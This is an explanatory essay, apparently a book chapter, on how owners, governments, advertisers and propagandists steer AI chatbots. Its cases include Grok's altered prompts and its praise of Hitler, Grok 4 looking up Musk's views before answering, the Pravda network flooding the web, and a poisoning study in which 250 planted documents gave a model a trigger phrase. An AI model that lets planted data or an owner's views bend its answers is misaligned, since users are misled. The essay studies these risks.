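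xAI said someone made another unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about a dog photo and a baseball player. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, review changes to them more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock.

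xAI next changed those published prompts over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

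xAI's apology gave a different cause. It said that a separate update had accidentally brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people. The company said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment, and that the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Both sets of instructions could have contributed.

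The same week, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this on July 11. When he asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). In a statement that Willison quoted, xAI said the model had reasoned that, because it had no opinion of its own, it should align itself with the company. If that is right, the owner's views influenced the answers without anyone ordering it.

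The New York Times also measured a slower shift in Grok's answers. It asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation through xAI's developer interface, using each of the past prompts in turn. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reported that a business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. The tilt therefore came mostly from the prompts and not from training. Reporters could run this test because xAI had published the old prompts.

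| What happened in 2025 | How outsiders found out | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February: instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Users read the prompt | Removed it once users complained |
| May 14: "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Users saw bizarre replies | Restored the old prompt within about two days |
| July 8: praise of Hitler | Users saw offensive replies | Disabled the bot after 16 hours |
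| July: searches for Musk's opinions | Users saw the search queries | Changed the prompt by July 15 |
| May to July: most political answers move right | Reporters reran old prompts | Restored a "politically incorrect" prompt on July 15 |

xAI reacted quickly to changes that embarrassed it. The political shift that the Times measured was largely what Musk had asked for in public, so xAI had no accident to correct.

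### Choosing the sources

In October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he accuses of left-wing bias. It began with 855,279 articles and no human editors. An analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that most of its text closely follows Wikipedia and that the two differ most on controversial subjects. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports their finding that about 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, went to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or worse. They also found that Grokipedia cited the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia never cited it.

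Among Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects, 85% cited at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% on Wikipedia. Part of that gap may exist because Grokipedia's pages have more citations. The figures imply about 50 citations per Grokipedia article, and if 6% of citations were unreliable and spread at random, 95% of articles with 50 citations would have at least one unreliable source. But 22% of Grokipedia's controversial pages cited a source that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 2% on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's pages would need about twelve times as many citations as Wikipedia's for the number of citations alone to explain that difference. Musk's supporters would object that the sources were judged by Wikipedia's own list, which they consider biased.

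Corrections to an entry depend on the same AI system that wrote it. Renée DiResta, who researches online manipulation, read the false claim in her own entry that her team had censored 22 million tweets. She reported it through a suggestion box, and the entry changed about two weeks later. On Wikipedia she could have presented her evidence to human editors and appealed.

Grokipedia can also influence assistants that Musk doesn't own, which treat it as just another website. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions.

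Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, steers its assistant, which runs on Perplexity's technology, by restricting which outlets it cites. In a few hours of testing, DiResta saw it repeatedly cite Fox News, The Epoch Times, The Washington Times and Just the News. The only mainstream outlet it cited was Time, once. Yet it told her that the 2020 election had not been stolen, which DiResta attributes to its reliance on Fox articles that conceded the point. Restricting the sources did not fully control the assistant's answers, because even friendly outlets have to worry about accuracy and defamation suits.

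### Advertising

Advertising could give the owners of assistants a milder version of the rating agencies' conflict of interest. In 1998, before Google sold any advertisements, its founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says.

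Outsiders have little evidence on whether that promise is kept. They could compare answers from accounts with advertisements and accounts without them. This would reveal a bias that appears only in accounts with advertisements, but not a bias built into a model that both kinds of account use.

Users would probably not notice hidden advertisements in a chatbot's answers by themselves. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues tested a chatbot that put product placements in its answers on 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. OpenAI promised labelled advertisements, unlike those in the experiment, so the results mainly suggest how easily a company could break such a promise without users noticing.

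### China's rules

In July 2023, seven Chinese government bodies issued interim measures for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. The measures also forbid discrimination, obscenity and false information. Their stated aims are to support the healthy development of AI and protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

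In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical document that turned these rules into tests. A provider must keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The provider must also keep 500 questions that the model should answer, including ones about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The second test prevents providers from simply making the model refuse every question about China, so the model also has to give acceptable answers.

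Critics object that a rule against harming the national image can ban true statements, and that officials decide what counts as harm, even when people ask about those officials' own conduct.

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested how chatbots handled false claims that favour China (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap came mainly from refusals to answer. A refusal withholds the truth but doesn't state a falsehood, and users can see it and ask elsewhere. The 53% therefore overstates how often the Chinese chatbots actively misled people.

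Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove refusals. Perplexity did this in February 2025 with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Perplexity knew which topics to work on because the refusals were easy to see. An answer that leaves something out without saying so would be harder to find and correct.

China's control of its press also affects Western models, which its AI rules don't govern. NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, which the chatbots repeated 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). Ten claims is a small sample, but a study in *Nature*, which NPR described in August 2026, also found that models were more positive about China's government when asked in Chinese, with the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom.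 A state that controls most of what people write in a language can influence models without approaching any AI company.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

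The order argues that ideological goals can make AI less accurate. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. It says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately, but should not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the government was using its purchasing power to push companies towards its own views. The order's text gives this some support, since its leading example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and all its examples of bias are ones that conservatives complain about. Companies tend to sell agencies much the same models they offer everyone else, so a condition on federal purchases could change the answers the public gets.

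Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies must ask sellers for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. The guidance makes the order milder in practice than its title suggests. The order also lets a company meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, the kind of disclosure that exposed xAI in February 2025.

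China's rules are much stricter than the American ones. They apply to every service offered to the public and require approval before launch, while a company that rejects the American terms loses only federal customers. But under both, a single government decision can affect many competing assistants.

### The Pravda network

Outsiders can't edit a chatbot's prompt, but they can try to influence its answers by publishing material online. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It began in April 2022 and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described the network as targeting chatbots more than human readers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's arguments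 about a third of the time.

NewsGuard counted at least 207 false claims across the network. If every article in 2024 had repeated one of them, each claim would have appeared about 17,000 times on average. A system that treats repetition as agreement could count these copies as thousands of sources, although by Goldman's rule they add no evidence to the first.

A third of answers were bad, but an ordinary user would not necessarily be misled a third of the time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard tests chatbots with prompts that imitate three kinds of user: an innocent one, one who asks leading questions and one trying to produce propaganda. A false answer also does not show that the network caused it. In *Stochastic lies*, an audit from October 2023, researchers put 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine to three chatbots, four times each. Depending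 on the chatbot, 27% to 44% of answers differed from the experts' answers. The figure for Perplexity was 36%, even though Kremlin-affiliated sources made up less than 1% of the references in its answers.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested the network's influence more directly in a 2025 paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Only 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They found little evidence that flooding the web had reshaped the models. The references seemed to appear where reliable sources were scarce, which researchers call a *data void*. The study was small, but its explanation also fits the one-person website that became a key source on the American midterms. Few other sites answered the same questions, so it didn't need millions of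 pages.

Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI, also emphasises these gaps in *AI and Data Voids*, but she is more worried about how propagandists exploit them. If these gaps are the cause, publishing a few reliable pages early could do more good than trying to remove millions of bad ones.

Another way to steer a chatbot is to plant documents in its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, and that the number needed hardly changed with the model's size. But the trigger phrase was rare, so the planted documents didn't have to outweigh other training text. To change what a model says about the war in Ukraine, they would have to outweigh a huge amount of accurate reporting.

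### Why the alarm and the reassurance fit together

NewsGuard (2025) reported in September that chatbots were spreading false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share of answers that debunked the claim therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Chatbots had started answering questions they used to avoid, and got roughly half of those right. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the rate of false answers in January was a little over 28%.

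A later test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR had results that sound much better. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put the questions to the six most-used chatbots in the United States and to four search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

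After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. ChatGPT also traced the reported signature counts for a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media, which is the kind of credibility judgment a user would want.

About a quarter of the answers still failed, close to the 28% that NewsGuard found in January. The tests used different claims and questions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But the change of tone comes at least as much from the comparison with search as from any improvement in the chatbots. NPR counted how often each tool failed to challenge a false story at all, and chatbots failed less often than search engines.

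This comparison used lenient standards for both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood, though a reader might click a different one. A chatbot could pass by adding a warning late in a misleading answer. Meta's assistant, for instance, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as reported fact and expressed doubt only in its sixth paragraph.

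The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers offered useful context.

After NPR contacted Microsoft, the failed questions no longer produced a summary, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. These changes could be the narrow patches Magnus warned about.

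Retrieved propaganda may still have done some harm. State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded, but the failures may have involved stories with few other sources available. A working paper by Morgan Wack, whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

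### Fresh claims

New stories have few reliable sources at first. Over five months, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake images that were still spreading and recorded 39 major errors. Many involved pictures or video (Full Fact, 2026). Grok said that an AI-generated film of a small boat crossing the Channel was real, and three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a September 2025 march for one in May 2026.

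Different assistants sometimes made the same error. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all mistook a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant for a real one. This is a collection of failures, so it doesn't show how often assistants fail, and some of the examples came from older models.

Publishing a correction did not always help. After Full Fact wrote about the claims, Grok still labelled the power-plant picture real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve answers once they enter a model's training data, but by then most people have stopped asking about the story.

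Full Fact got better answers from chatbots on settled subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. Their errors were more ordinary, such as giving outdated figures or presenting the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to the whole country. Propagandists probably have their best opportunity in the first day or two of a story, when the facts are unclear to everyone.

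### Are a few arbiters easier to capture, or easier to catch?

Suppose each assistant has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. On average, 10% of people get captured verdicts, whether everyone uses one assistant or the audience is split equally among ten. But with one assistant there is a 10% chance that everyone gets captured verdicts, while with ten the chance that more than half of people do is about one in 7,000.

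That protection depends on the companies being independent of one another, which is plausible mainly when the threat is an owner. Musk could change Grok's prompt but not Claude's. But a national law can bind every provider in a country, and a well-placed web page can mislead every assistant that retrieves it. Having ten companies instead of two may therefore add little protection against governments and propagandists if they all obey the same rules and search the same web.

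A widely used assistant attracts more scrutiny. Thousands of users saw Grok's replies in May 2025, and a reporter documented the problem the same day. An obscure assistant could have behaved that way for much longer before anyone noticed. But scrutiny is less likely to catch small changes. Suppose an assistant goes from siding with one party on half of contested questions to doing so on 90%. By a standard calculation, an auditor would need about 17 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the assistant goes from half to only 55%, the auditor would need about 1,560 answers from each. A set of 41 questions, asked once, would usually miss the smaller shift.

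The known cases were therefore probably the crude ones. They also left traces outsiders could read, such as a public prompt, a search query or a strange reply on a public site. A change made in training leaves none of these, and most assistants answer in private. Grok's long record of interference is partly due to how much of it people can see, so we can't conclude from it that other owners interfere less.

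The total number of attempts is hard to estimate from the known cases because the share that outsiders catch is unknown. Five known cases would suggest about six in all if outsiders catch four attempts in five, but a hundred if they catch one in twenty. The Grok cases do show that, at a large AI company in 2025, one employee could change the instructions of a widely used assistant without anyone's approval.

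Auditors also need something to compare an assistant with, as with the company-sponsored drug studies. The Times could identify Grok's prompt as the cause because it also had a version of Grok without the prompt. With just one assistant left, auditors could compare it only with its own past answers, if someone had kept them.
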